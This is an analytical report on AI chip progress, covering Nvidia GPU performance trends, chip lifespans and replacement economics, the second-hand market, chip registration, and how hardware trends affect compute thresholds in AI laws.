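Nvidia's favourite account of its progress is "Huang's law", named after its chief executive, Jensen Huang. In the 2024 version, the company reports a thousandfold gain in eight years, from 19 trillion operations a second on the P100 to 20,000 trillion on the B200, the first Blackwell chip. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that this compares 16-bit operations with 4-bit ones. Shorter numbers account for roughly a factor of four, sparsity for a factor of two and the B200's second die for another two. The remaining factor of about 65 came from specialised circuits, smaller transistors, higher power and other design changes.

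**Shorter numbers** can't add much more speed, now that the usual formats are down to 8 or 4 bits. Designers can still speed up the existing short formats by giving them more of the chip, as in Rubin, but they can't keep doing that indefinitely.

**Specialised circuits** produced the largest single jump in performance. Nvidia added 16-bit hardware in 2016 and tensor cores in 2017, which together raised 16-bit performance about tenfold. Introducing tensor cores was a one-time gain, but engineers keep enlarging them. Each tensor core in Rubin does twice as much work per step as one in Blackwell, so a multiplication that took four passes now takes two, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference*. Larger tensor cores leave less room for other circuits. Nvidia's 64-bit performance, which scientific simulations need, fell after the H100, and by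 2025 AMD's best chip was about 63 times as fast at such work.

**More silicon** is the simplest way to make a faster chip. A die can't be much bigger than about 800 mm², the most a lithography machine can expose at once. According to HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet*, both of Rubin's dies are at that limit, so Nvidia can add silicon only by joining more dies together. This raises performance per chip and TPP, but it improves price-performance much less because the buyer also pays for the extra silicon.

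**Smaller transistors** once made chips both faster and cheaper. In 2020 CSET estimated what TSMC would charge for a large chip with the same number of transistors at successive process nodes. The price fell from $331 at 16 nm to $274 at 10 nm and $233 at 7 nm, then rose slightly to $238 at 5 nm. The estimates imply that a wafer, the disc from which a factory cuts chips, held about 40 such chips at 7 nm and 71 at 5 nm. But the price of a wafer rose from $9,346 to $16,988, which cancelled the saving. Wafers became more expensive partly because each lithography machine for the newer process cost about $120 million.

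The comparison is a little unfair to 5 nm, which was in its first year of production, while the 7 nm factories had already depreciated substantially. A 5 nm chip also used 30% less power than a 7 nm chip at the same speed. TSMC does not publish its prices, so it is hard to say whether costs have kept flattening at 3 nm, the process used for Rubin. The silicon in an H100 costs a few hundred dollars, around 1% of the chip's price, and most of the rest goes on memory, packaging and Nvidia's margin, so transistor costs could rise a good deal before buyers noticed.

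Memory has been the slowest part to improve. When a chip calculates faster than its memory can supply numbers, some of its circuits sit idle, and the ratio of 16-bit performance to memory bandwidth in Nvidia's GPUs has grown by about a third each year. High-bandwidth memory helped when Nvidia adopted it in 2016, but it is expensive, so bandwidth per dollar barely improved. Rubin is a partial exception, with about 2.4 times the bandwidth of Blackwell Ultra but only about 1.8 times the 16-bit speed. Its memory capacity hardly grew. Its 8-bit speed rose almost fourfold, so calculation still pulled further ahead of bandwidth for work with 8-bit numbers. Nvidia lists Rubin's bandwidth at 19.2 terabytes a second, although Tom's Hardware had reported 22 before deliveries began. The lower figure is 26 times the bandwidth of a P100, a gain of nearly 40% a year.

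Counts of operations may understate recent hardware progress because they leave out improvements in memory and in the links between chips. Epoch AI's index of how well hardware runs AI agents includes both. By that index, the world's capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Nvidia claims even bigger gains for Rubin, including running some models at a tenth of Blackwell's cost, but these are the company's own projections for workloads it chose.

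**Power** is the last source. The rated power consumption of Nvidia's best GPU rose from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 in 2025. For Rubin, Nvidia plans on 40,000 chips in a 100-megawatt data centre, or 2,500 watts per chip including cooling and supporting equipment. Better efficiency would ease this, but efficiency gains may be slowing. According to Epoch AI, the B200 of 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, a gain of roughly 32% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that efficiency at 16 bits grew 55% a year across Nvidia's best chips since 2007. The 32% figure is weak evidence because it compares only two chips, though it is consistent with the slower growth in density.

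### A forecast that GPUs would stop improving

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* forecast that GPUs of the present type would stop getting faster sometime between 2027 and 2035. Its model used data on 1,948 GPUs released from 2006 to 2021. Transistor size and the number of cores, the small processing units that work in parallel, explained nearly all of the progress.

Epoch AI extended the trends in transistor size and core count until each reached a limit. Transistors would stop shrinking somewhere above 0.7 nm, which is not much more than the width of an atom. Designers could then still add cores by building each one from fewer transistors, until the cores could not get any simpler. Across 1,000 simulations with varying limits, the median date was 2030 for the limit on transistor size and 2033 for the limit on adding cores. Performance levelled off between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ 32-bit operations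 a second.

Rubin performs 1.3 × 10¹⁴ such operations a second, so Nvidia has reached the bottom of that range just before the forecast period begins. The top of the range is almost eight times Rubin's speed. More importantly, the forecast excludes tensor cores, which perform most of the arithmetic in AI. Rubin's tensor cores perform 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in a shortened 32-bit format, and 3.5 × 10¹⁶ at 4 bits. The forecast could therefore be right about ordinary 32-bit arithmetic even if AI chips keep improving.

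The dates are also uncertain. Epoch AI used process node names as a proxy for transistor size, after checking that the two had moved together in the past. But it had few recent designs to check, and node names no longer correspond to any physical dimension. If the sizes in the names shrink faster than the transistors do, the model reaches the atomic limit too soon. The model also leaves out stacking circuits on top of one another. The first part of the forecast, that transistors will stop shrinking around 2030, remains plausible, though AI chips could keep improving after that. A 2022 industry roadmap that Epoch AI cites gave a similar date of 2028 for the end of shrinking.

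### The next few years

Nvidia used to release a new data-centre design about every two years, with the A100 in 2020, the H100 in 2022 and Blackwell in 2024. It then released Blackwell Ultra in 2025 and Rubin in 2026. Its 2025 roadmap scheduled Rubin Ultra for the second half of 2027, with four dies and about twice Rubin's 4-bit speed, but HWCooling relays unconfirmed reports that Nvidia has cancelled the four-die version for technical reasons. According to Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*, there were also rumours that the next rack design had slipped from 2027 to 2028, and Huang did not address them when the company insisted in July that its roadmap was intact. A one-year delay would probably produce another flat stretch like the one before mid-2024, which would be hard to distinguish from a lasting slowdown at the time.

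AI might speed up chip design. Google has used machine learning for several years to arrange components on its TPUs, though outside researchers have disputed how much this improves on conventional software. The technique has not produced an obvious jump in any of the trends above. Since a chip takes years to go from design to mass production, the much stronger AI systems of 2026 cannot have had much influence on the chips now on sale. These systems could help engineers find better layouts and circuits, but they would not enlarge the area that a lithography machine can expose, and new memory factories would still take years to build.

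Density growth has slowed, the cost per transistor had stopped falling by 2020, and the computing power sold each year is growing more slowly than it did in 2023. TPP and price-performance so far show no lasting slowdown, but that could change once designers have exhausted the gains from shorter number formats and extra dies. If nothing replaced those methods, performance per chip would grow only as fast as the 16-bit performance of a single die, which has recently been about 20% a year, compared with the 72% a year by which TPP rose between the H100 and Rubin. The generation after Rubin will be an early test, because it will have to improve without a shorter number format and perhaps without more dies.

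## How long AI chips stay in use

If new AI chips improve more slowly, owners have less reason to scrap the ones they already have. How much longer they would keep them depends on what ends a chip's working life now, and arguments about this often mix up four lifespans. A chip's physical life ends when it fails for good. Its accounting life is the number of years over which the owner spreads the purchase price in its accounts. Its economic life ends when the owner would save money by replacing it. Its frontier life ends when developers stop training the largest models on it. A slowdown would lengthen a chip's economic and frontier lives but not its physical life, so if chips wore out after three years anyway, slower progress would hardly change how long they stay in use.

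### How soon chips wear out

In *Lifespan of AI Chips*, a widely discussed post from Princeton, Kshirsagar put the useful life of AI chips at one to three years, because of both obsolescence and wear. For wear, he relied on an unnamed Google architect, who thought that GPUs in heavy use last one or two years, or three at most, but gave no failure data. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traced the architect's remark to a screenshot posted by an anonymous investor. He suspects the remark came from a service that pays industry insiders to answer questions, which would reward them for sounding confident.

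Failure data from one supercomputer suggest that few AI chips need replacing each year. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan et al., 2025) examines Delta, at the University of Illinois, whose operators replaced 4 of 448 A100s in 895 days and 2 of 608 H100s in 146 days. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) converts these figures to annual rates of 0.36% for the A100 and 0.82% for the H100. Six replacements are too few for a precise rate. Delta's chips were also fairly new and lightly used, with average utilisation of 51% for the A100s and 41% for the H100s.

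Errors are far more common than replacements, and some of the more pessimistic failure rates come from counting errors. Delta's A100s had 14,821 critical errors in the same period, but a retry, reset or reboot usually fixed them. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, faulty GPUs and GPU memory interrupted training 220 times in 54 days. People often convert this to a failure rate of 9% a year, but Zeoli points out that Meta was counting interrupted jobs, not discarded chips.

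Chips in heavier use have also lasted. GPUs in the French supercomputer Jean Zay are busy 85–94% of the time for five to six years and then move to lighter work for several more, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026). Zeoli reports that Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran 27,756 V100s, Nvidia's 2017 design, at over 80% utilisation for five and a half years. Only 0.4% of them had a double-bit memory error, though this is only one kind of chip fault.

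The main contrary evidence comes from Titan, an older Oak Ridge machine with 18,688 GPUs. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that 30% of computing power is lost each year, because Titan's GPUs lasted 2.8 years on average before failing. But Goedecke found from the same machine's survival curves that over 95% of the GPUs in its best-cooled cages were still working after three years. A steady loss of 30% a year would have left fewer than half. GPUs in Titan's upper cages ran hotter and survived less well, and some of the machine's GPUs failed much earlier than expected. The 30% figure therefore seems a poor guide to a well-cooled modern cluster, although new chips draw far more power than Titan's did and nobody has yet tracked a large number of them as they age.

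### Accounting life and life at the frontier

Large cloud companies write off their chips over five or six years. In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused them of understating depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028 by assuming lifetimes that were too long, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. Nvidia's finance chief replied that A100s sold six years earlier were still fully used. Accounting lifetimes are weak evidence of when chips leave service, since an owner can keep running a chip whose book value is zero. Lenders are more cautious, and Zeoli reports that borrowers repay loans secured on GPUs over three to five years. He also estimates that an H100 bought in late 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server and network, earned about $50,000 after running costs in its first two years, which more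 than covered the purchase price.

Epoch AI measured the time from each AI chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it, counting a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when published. For the five designs from the V100 onwards that had apparently stopped being used to train frontier models, the median was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5. Seven older designs had a median of 2.6 years. Epoch AI assumed a chip was no longer used for frontier training once seven months had passed without a new frontier model trained on it. This could make some lifespans slightly too short, while the delay between training a model and announcing it makes them slightly too long.

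Five designs are too few to establish a trend, and the longer lives of the newer chips may have little to do with the pace of improvement. Developers began training on industrial-scale clusters of a single chip design at about that time, and a company that has bought tens of thousands of identical chips will be reluctant to replace them.

Cloud providers keep renting out chips for years after developers stop training frontier models on them. Google Cloud shut down its last P100s in September 2026, after nine years by Zeoli's count. Microsoft's Azure retired the V100 after eight years, and both companies dropped the older K80 after about seven. Zeoli says none of these chips had stopped working. Nvidia had also ended support for the V100's generation in its main programming software in August 2025, which makes an old chip harder to maintain even if it still works.

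### When it pays to replace a working chip

The price of a chip that somebody already owns is spent, whether or not the chip keeps running. The owner should therefore compare only the cost of running it with the whole cost of getting the same work from a new one, and replace it when:

running cost of old chip ÷ its performance > (purchase cost + running cost of new chip) ÷ its performance

All costs are per hour. If the owner can sell the old chip, the proceeds are another reason to replace it, but the chip remains in the installed stock because the buyer runs it.

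The table applies the rule to an H100 and a GB200, a version of Blackwell that Nvidia sells in racks of 72. The prices and power draw come from *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) and include storage and networking. The performance figures come from SemiAnalysis, the chip research firm that published the article. Zeoli puts the running cost of an H100 at about $0.40 an hour, most of it for space in a data centre. The GB200's running cost is that figure scaled up in proportion to its power draw.

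| | H100 | GB200 |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price per chip | $31,000 | $54,000 |
| Purchase price per hour, spread over five years | $0.71 | $1.24 |
| Power draw of the chip | 700 watts | 1,200 watts |
| Running cost per hour | $0.40 | $0.69 |
| Full cost per hour | $1.11 | $1.92 |
| 16-bit performance (H100 = 1) | 1 | 2.5 |
| Full cost of one H100-hour of work | $1.11 | $0.76 |

These full costs are close to SemiAnalysis's survey-based estimates of $1.17 and $1.86 an hour, published in July 2026 in *GLM 5/5.1 · Performance per Dollar*. A company buying its first chips should choose the GB200, which does the same work for about a third less. But a company that already has H100s should keep them, because switching would raise its cost from $0.40 to $0.76.

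That changes as new chips improve. If their full cost per unit of work falls in step with performance per dollar, the owner should wait this long:

years until replacement = ln(0.76 ÷ 0.40) ÷ ln(1 + yearly improvement)

If 16-bit performance per dollar keeps improving at its long-run rate of 41% a year, the H100 becomes uneconomic 1.9 years after August 2025, when the prices were recorded, which is mid-2027. At half that rate, it becomes uneconomic after 3.4 years, in early 2029. With no improvement, the owner should keep the H100 until it breaks.

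The 2029 date is probably too late, however, because a slowdown would also keep the new chip useful for longer. Its owner could spread the price over more years, making it a more attractive replacement. Spreading each chip's price over exactly the years until its replacement under the rule gives an H100 bought new an economic life of 3.6 years if chips improve by 41% a year, and 5.3 years at half that rate. Halving the rate of progress therefore lengthens a chip's economic life by only about half.

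Cloud providers have evidently kept chips for much longer than 3.6 years. They can't always buy as many new chips as they want, and moving customers to different hardware costs money. The rule includes neither factor, so the ratio between the two lifetimes is more useful than either lifetime alone.

How long a chip stays in use also depends on the type of work. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* gives the cost of running DeepSeek R1, a large model, at one typical speed as $0.59 per million tokens (roughly, word fragments) on an H100 and $0.082 on a GB200. Running costs alone are about a third of the H100's full cost, or $0.20, which is more than twice the full cost of the GB200. For this job, the owner should have replaced the H100 some time ago. A cloud company could sensibly take its H100s off one task and keep them on another.

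Research on reducing data centres' carbon emissions also links faster hardware progress to earlier replacement. *EcoServe* (2025) recommends different lifetimes for a server's GPUs and its other parts, because GPUs gain efficiency quickly and the rest does not. *CEO-DC* (2025) cites one such proposal to replace GPUs every two years but keep CPUs for four. Although these are recommendations rather than records of what owners do, the CPU is a reasonable model for a GPU that has stopped improving quickly.

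### When electricity is the limit

The rule assumes that the owner can add new chips without removing old ones. If a site has no spare electricity, every old chip takes up power that a better one could use, so the owner has to compare old and new chips by profit per watt.

A data centre with 700 kilowatts for its chips can run 1,000 H100s or 583 GB200s, and the GB200s would do the work of about 1,475 H100s. If customers pay *p* dollars for an H100-hour of work, the H100s earn 1,000 × (*p* − 0.40) dollars an hour after running costs. The GB200s earn 1,475 × *p* dollars an hour minus their full cost of about $1,120 an hour, so they earn more than the H100s when *p* is above roughly $1.52. One-year contracts for an H100 cost $2.35 an hour in March 2026. At that price, an owner short of electricity should have replaced its H100s, while an owner with plenty of electricity should have kept them.

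Kshirsagar's follow-up post, Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, used this argument against the idea that second-hand demand would support old chips. He expected that once enough Blackwell chips were available, the H100 would be untenable at any rent in power-constrained data centres. He also thought that rents in December 2025, at $2.10 an hour for an H100 and $1.35 for an A100, had fallen to running costs plus a small margin. Zeoli's $0.40 estimate of running costs suggests that the margin was large.

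Replacing old chips to save electricity makes sense where electricity is scarce and new chips are not. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that power was the most common constraint in 2024 and 2025, but that chip production had become the tighter one by 2026. It makes no sense to retire an old chip if its replacement won't arrive for a year. Older buildings can also keep older chips in use. The processors in a 72-chip GB200 rack together draw about 86 kilowatts, which a site designed for earlier servers may be unable to supply or cool.

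A slowdown would also weaken the incentive to replace old chips when electricity is scarce, provided that gains in energy efficiency slowed along with gains in speed. If a new chip did no more work per watt than an old one, replacing the old one would free no power.

### Why old chips gained value in 2026

Rental prices for older chips fell for two years and then rose. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose 38%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. The figures come from a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers. SemiAnalysis checks them against actual transactions, including some that it arranged itself, so it is not fully independent of the market. It also reports that some customers renewed H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed to two or three years earlier.

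The A100 was also in demand at six years old. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, by Ornn, a company that sells data on compute prices, reports that the share of listed A100s that customers were renting rose from 74% to 90% between March and September 2026. Spot rents rose by 20% even though more A100s were on offer. In August, CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, disclosed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, when the design will be nine years old. Its chief executive said that older chips were renting for at least as much as they had years before. That can't be true of every contract, since Zeoli reports A100s renting for $1.02 to $1.58 an hour, down from $4.10 when Amazon began renting them out in 2020. Even the lower price is two and a half times the running cost.

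Old chips have most likely held their value because buyers could not get enough new ones, rather than because hardware progress has begun to slow. At 16 bits, a GB200 does eight times the work of an A100, so it can replace an hour of A100 work for about $0.24, while the A100 costs $0.40 to run. Under the replacement rule, an owner who could buy unlimited GB200s at the 2025 price should have scrapped its A100s, but CoreWeave found a customer for its A100s for three more years.

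CNAS attributes the shortage to demand from AI companies growing faster than they or their suppliers had expected, after TSMC and the memory makers had invested cautiously in 2023 and 2024. By late 2025 TSMC's 3 nm factories were running at or beyond full capacity, and a new factory takes two to four years to build. Meta said it would keep some older data centres open for longer because it could not buy servers fast enough. The newest chips were also scarce and expensive, and SemiAnalysis found customers competing to pay $14 an hour for a B200 on Amazon's cloud. If hardware progress slowed, old chips would keep more of their value relative to new ones, but there would be no particular reason for the rent on both to rise.

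Some old chips can run certain models more cheaply than newer chips. Ornn estimates that an A100 can run gpt-oss-120b, which uses only a small share of its parameters for each token, for $0.12 per million output tokens, compared with $0.27 on an H100 and $0.15 on a B200. These estimates use September rents, assume full utilisation and combine tests that different parties ran with different software. Ornn does not claim that such models caused the rise in A100 rents.

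The shortage is still a useful guide to what a slowdown would do, because both make old chips more attractive relative to new ones. A shortage does this by raising the new chip's price, and a slowdown by holding down its performance. In 2026 owners responded to the shortage by extending contracts and delaying retirements, and worn-out hardware did not stop them. They would probably respond to a slowdown in the same way, though more gradually. Once new factories open, clouds may retire several years' worth of A100s and H100s within a short time, whereas a lasting slowdown would not lead to a similar burst of retirements.

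### The second-hand market

AI chips lose value slowly at first and then very fast. *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives second-hand prices up to March 2026. A V100 with 16 gigabytes of memory had fallen from $10,000 at launch to $60, and a 40-gigabyte A100 from $12,000 to $1,900. A used H100 still cost $18,500. In China, where the newest chips are hard to get, a system of H200s that cost 2.45 million yuan in February 2025 was worth 3 million yuan after more than a year of use, according to a report relayed by TrendForce.

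Cao and colleagues also built a cluster of 128 V100s entirely from used parts and ran it for a year. Building it today would cost about $22,000, compared with $600,000 for a new server with eight B200s. They stress-tested the GPUs first and removed weak ones, and only one failed during the year. The cluster served a small model with 8 billion parameters more than three times as fast as a single B200. With a 70-billion-parameter model, it ran at 4% of the speed of the eight-B200 server, because the work had to pass through dozens of chips with little memory each.

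128 V100s have the same rated computing power as 16 H100s, but they did the work of nearly eight H100s on the small model and less than one on the large model. An authority that counts old chips in H100-equivalents could therefore overestimate what their owner can do with them.

Whether such chips are worth running depends on local electricity prices. With the larger model, the V100s used $0.07 of electricity per million tokens at Chinese prices and $0.20 at American ones. A new B200 server, including its purchase price spread over three years, cost $0.17 in China and $0.18 in the United States. By the replacement rule, the V100s are no longer worth running in America but still are in China, at least for someone who can't buy anything better. Used A100s were cheaper than both, at $0.06 in China with the purchase price included.

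An American cloud company that retires a chip because of its electricity bill can sell it to a buyer with cheaper power. The chip then passes from a large, well-known owner to one that may be small and obscure. The V100, with a TPP of about 2,000, is below the main US export threshold, but the A100 and H100 are above it, and they will eventually enter the second-hand market too.

### Stockpiles, resale and registration

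Suppose a government hides 100,000 H100s before a ban on advanced AI, as Barnett fears some would. If performance per dollar rises by 41% a year, a rival that spends the same sum five years later gets 5.6 times as much computing power. At half that rate, the rival gets 2.5 times as much. The hidden chips would still be behind, but their owner could more easily make up the difference with more chips or better algorithms.

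Other governments could not count on the stockpile wearing out either. At the H100 replacement rate measured on Delta, the stockpile would lose about 4,000 chips in five years. At the 30% a year that GATE assumes, it would lose more than three-quarters of its chips. What is known about recent chips suggests that the lower rate is more realistic, though a secret site with improvised cooling could lose chips faster. The owner would also need electricity, spare parts and people who can maintain software that Nvidia no longer supports.

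Chips that keep their value are also more attractive to thieves and smugglers. A used H100 sells for about 300 times as much as a used V100. CNAS thinks the current shortage already makes action against smuggling more urgent.

But a slow-growing, long-lived stock is easier to register because fewer of its chips are new. Zeoli calculates that 61% of installed chips are two years old or younger when the stock grows by 50% a year, compared with 33% when it doesn't grow. In a constant stock of 10 million chips, owners would replace about 1.7 million a year if each chip lasted six years, and 1.1 million if each lasted nine. An inspector who visited every two or three years would find mostly the same chips in the same places.

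How longer use affects governability depends largely on who keeps the chips. Goedecke notes that the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that the business had never retired an A100 server. If a slowdown encourages companies like Amazon to keep their chips, a register would need to cover relatively few owners, and most chips would change hands less often. Lenders may also help, because a bank that has accepted GPUs as collateral presumably wants to know where they are. However, a chip that lasts longer has more years in which it could be resold, perhaps to a buyer as small as Cao and colleagues.

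An authority could therefore register chips most easily while their first owners still have them. The shortage has extended that period for the A100 and H100, but that period will probably end for many of these chips once clouds can buy as many new ones as they want.

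## Training costs and compute thresholds when chips improve slowly

A chip register records who owns each chip but not which models it was used to train. Compute thresholds instead apply to models, based on the number of operations used to train them. If hardware improves more slowly, a fixed threshold should cover only a few models for longer, because the operations needed to cross it would stay expensive. How much longer depends on what else is increasing training compute.

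### Where the growth in training compute comes from

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, and computing power per dollar has risen 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplying these two rates gives 5.2-fold annual growth, which accounts for the whole increase. Because growth compounds, the contributions are best compared on a logarithmic scale, where cheaper computing accounts for about a quarter of the growth and higher spending for the rest.

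Part of the extra spending pays for longer runs, since a developer that trains for longer uses more chip-hours. In a separate analysis of the largest models released since 2018, Epoch AI split the growth in a way that shows this:

| | Growth per year | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69-fold | about two-fifths |
| Length of the run | 1.53-fold | a third |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41-fold | about a quarter |

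The three rates multiply to 3.6-fold a year. Epoch AI measured 4.2-fold directly and attributes the difference to models for which it does not know all three quantities.

A slowdown in hardware progress would matter more in the 2030s than it would today. If price-performance stopped improving now and spending kept growing at its current rate, training compute would still grow 3.5-fold a year. The largest run would take 22 months to become ten times larger, a modest change from 17 months now. But spending can't grow 3.5-fold a year for long. In the median scenario of Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the largest training cluster costs $200 billion by 2030, after which shortages of electricity and chips limit growth in investment to 20% a year. If hardware kept improving at close to its present rate, it would then add more to training compute than spending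 would.

### Why slower progress makes longer runs worthwhile

Developers could make up for some of the lost progress by training for longer. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, considered a developer with a fixed budget that wants a model by a deadline *T* and has to decide on the date *S* when it will buy its chips and start. If price-performance grows at a continuous rate *g*, each dollar buys this much computation by the deadline:

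computation per dollar = H₀ × e^(gS) × (T − S)

H₀ is price-performance at the start. Waiting another month gets the developer better chips but leaves it a month less to train. The gain and the loss balance when the run lasts 1/*g* years. At the rate of hardware progress that Sevilla and colleagues used, about 32% a year, the best length is 3.6 years, compared with 2.5 years at 49% and 7.2 years at 15%. If chips don't improve at all, the developer gains nothing by waiting and should start at once.

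Real runs are much shorter. Epoch AI treats 100 days as typical for frontier models such as GPT-4 and Grok-3. One reason is that algorithms also improve, and a developer largely fixes its training recipe at the start, so the recipe is outdated by the end of a long run. Adding the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency to *g* shortens the best length. With algorithms improving threefold a year and hardware 35%, Epoch AI calculates 8.6 months. With the same algorithmic progress, the formula gives 8.0 months if hardware improves at 49% a year, 9.7 months at 15%, and 10.9 months with no hardware progress.

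A complete halt in hardware progress would justify training runs about a third longer, letting the same chips do about a third more work in each run. This one-time gain is smaller than what hardware progress now provides in a year. Frontier runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach the 8.6-month limit on worthwhile run length in about May 2027, with a range of 2025 to 2029. If hardware stopped improving, the limit would rise to 10.9 months, and developers would reach it roughly eight months later.

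A training run that takes 12,000 chips at the shorter length would take 8,800 at the longer one. The smaller cluster would be slightly easier to hide, but an authority would have three more months to find it in operation. Lengthening a run would not help anyone stay under a compute threshold, because the threshold counts total operations however long they take.

The model assumes that developers buy their chips. Sevilla and colleagues say it does not fit those who rent a small part of a cloud's capacity, who do best to wait until near the deadline and then train briefly on very many chips. The model also leaves out breakdowns, which discourage long runs. When Meta trained its OPT model, hardware failures and other faults usually stopped training within a day or two.

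### What it costs to cross a threshold

An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second at its peak, and training typically achieves between 20% and 60% of that. At 40%, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes:

10²⁶ ÷ (9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds ≈ 70 million chip-hours

In mid-October 2026, customers were paying an average of $2.74 an hour to rent an H100, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At that rate, the run would cost about $190 million. At the median advertised price of $3.53, it would cost nearly $250 million. A company that owned its H100s, at a full cost of $1.11 an hour, would pay about $78 million.

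The next table starts from the rental figure and shows what the same number of operations would cost five years later if rents fall in step with improvements in price-performance.

| Yearly gain in price-performance | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Cost today | $192 million | $19 million |
| After five years at 49% | $26 million | $2.6 million |
| After five years at 15% | $96 million | $9.6 million |
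| After five years with no gain | $192 million | $19 million |

Rents do not always fall when price-performance improves. H100 rents rose in 2026 even though better chips were on sale, so a long shortage could keep training costs up on any of these paths. The figures also cover only a single successful run and exclude staff, data and earlier experiments.

Even so, the paths differ in who could afford a 10²⁶-operation training run. At $192 million, it would still be limited to large companies, governments and a few heavily backed start-ups. A well-funded start-up could pay $26 million for one run, and a large research grant could cover $2.6 million.

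### How many models the laws would cover

The European Union's compute threshold is 10²⁵ operations, lower than the 10²⁶ used in California's frontier AI law, SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act. The European Commission's AI Office was due to start enforcing the EU's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

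Both thresholds will soon cover many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10²⁶. Epoch AI expects over 200 above 10²⁶ by 2030, with scenarios ranging from about 60 to about 500. The first known model above 10²⁶, xAI's Grok-3, came out in February 2025. The number of organisations will be smaller than the number of models because most developers release several. But both forecasts extrapolate from Epoch AI's list of notable models, which leaves out many smaller ones.

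Kumar and Manning's data also give a rough way to isolate the effect of hardware. They found that models in each tenfold range of size receive about ten times as much compute in total as models in the range below. Each range must therefore contain about the same number of models, and in their forecast the top range contains about 15 a year. If developers' budgets stay the same and computing gets *c* times cheaper, every model can grow by a factor of *c*, and this many more will pass a fixed threshold each year:

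additional models per year ≈ 15 × log₁₀(*c*)

Five years of hardware progress at 49% a year would put about 13 more models a year above the threshold. Progress at 15% a year would add four or five, and no progress would add none. Five years of spending growth at 3.5-fold a year would add about 41. A threshold would therefore cover noticeably fewer models if hardware progress slowed, but the number would still grow as spending rose.

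Epoch AI reached a similar ranking when it varied each input to its forecast. Hardware mattered much less than investment, partly because investment is much harder to predict. Epoch AI's scenarios for the cost of the largest cluster in 2030 run from $30 billion to $1 trillion. Hardware looks unimportant in the forecast mainly because Epoch AI did not expect its rate of progress to change much. A five-year halt in price-performance progress would cut the largest training run to about a seventh of the size it would reach with progress of 49% a year. Cutting the cost of the largest cluster in 2030 from the median scenario's $200 billion to $30 billion would have roughly the same effect.

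As chips get cheaper, more models cross a fixed compute threshold. Legislators can avoid this by tying the threshold to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning find that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest would catch a median of 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, with no clear trend, because the threshold rises as cheaper chips allow larger runs. California's revenue test also works well, since cheaper chips alone do not bring a small company under the heavier duties.

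The EU has been slow to adjust its fixed compute threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare local firms, and that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still had not committed to a revision by April 2026, although tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months. Such delays would do less harm if hardware progress slowed.

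### Whether better algorithms outweigh better chips

A better algorithm lets a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations, but it does not make 10²⁶ operations much cheaper. People who expect a slowdown to change little often argue that algorithms improve so fast that the price of computing hardly matters. That argument is mostly irrelevant to a threshold's legal reach, but it does bear on who can obtain a given capability, which thresholds are meant to track.

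Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate algorithms from hardware by starting with the prices that users pay. They collected archived prices of language models from April 2024 to October 2025, along with records of how much text each model had to process and write to complete tests of science, mathematics and programming. For each test they then fitted a regression:

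log(price of running the test) = β₀ + β₁ × score + β₂ × time

The last coefficient, β₂, measures how fast the price falls for models with equal scores. Among models that offered the best score for their price, the price fell by a factor of five to ten each year. Competition caused some of that fall, so Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at models with openly available weights, which any company can host and should therefore sell at thin margins. They divided the remaining fall by the fall in hardware prices, which left a gain of about threefold a year from algorithms.

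This figure is for the cost of running models, but compute thresholds apply to training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 blog post, accepts the threefold figure but attributes most of it to distillation from ever better large models, which still have to be trained. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) combines the two kinds of evidence more readily. It cites an estimate that the compute needed to train a model to a fixed level halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, a 2.7-fold fall each year, and notes that the running-cost figure is close to this once adjusted for hardware. The agreement is encouraging, but two different processes could produce similar numbers by chance.

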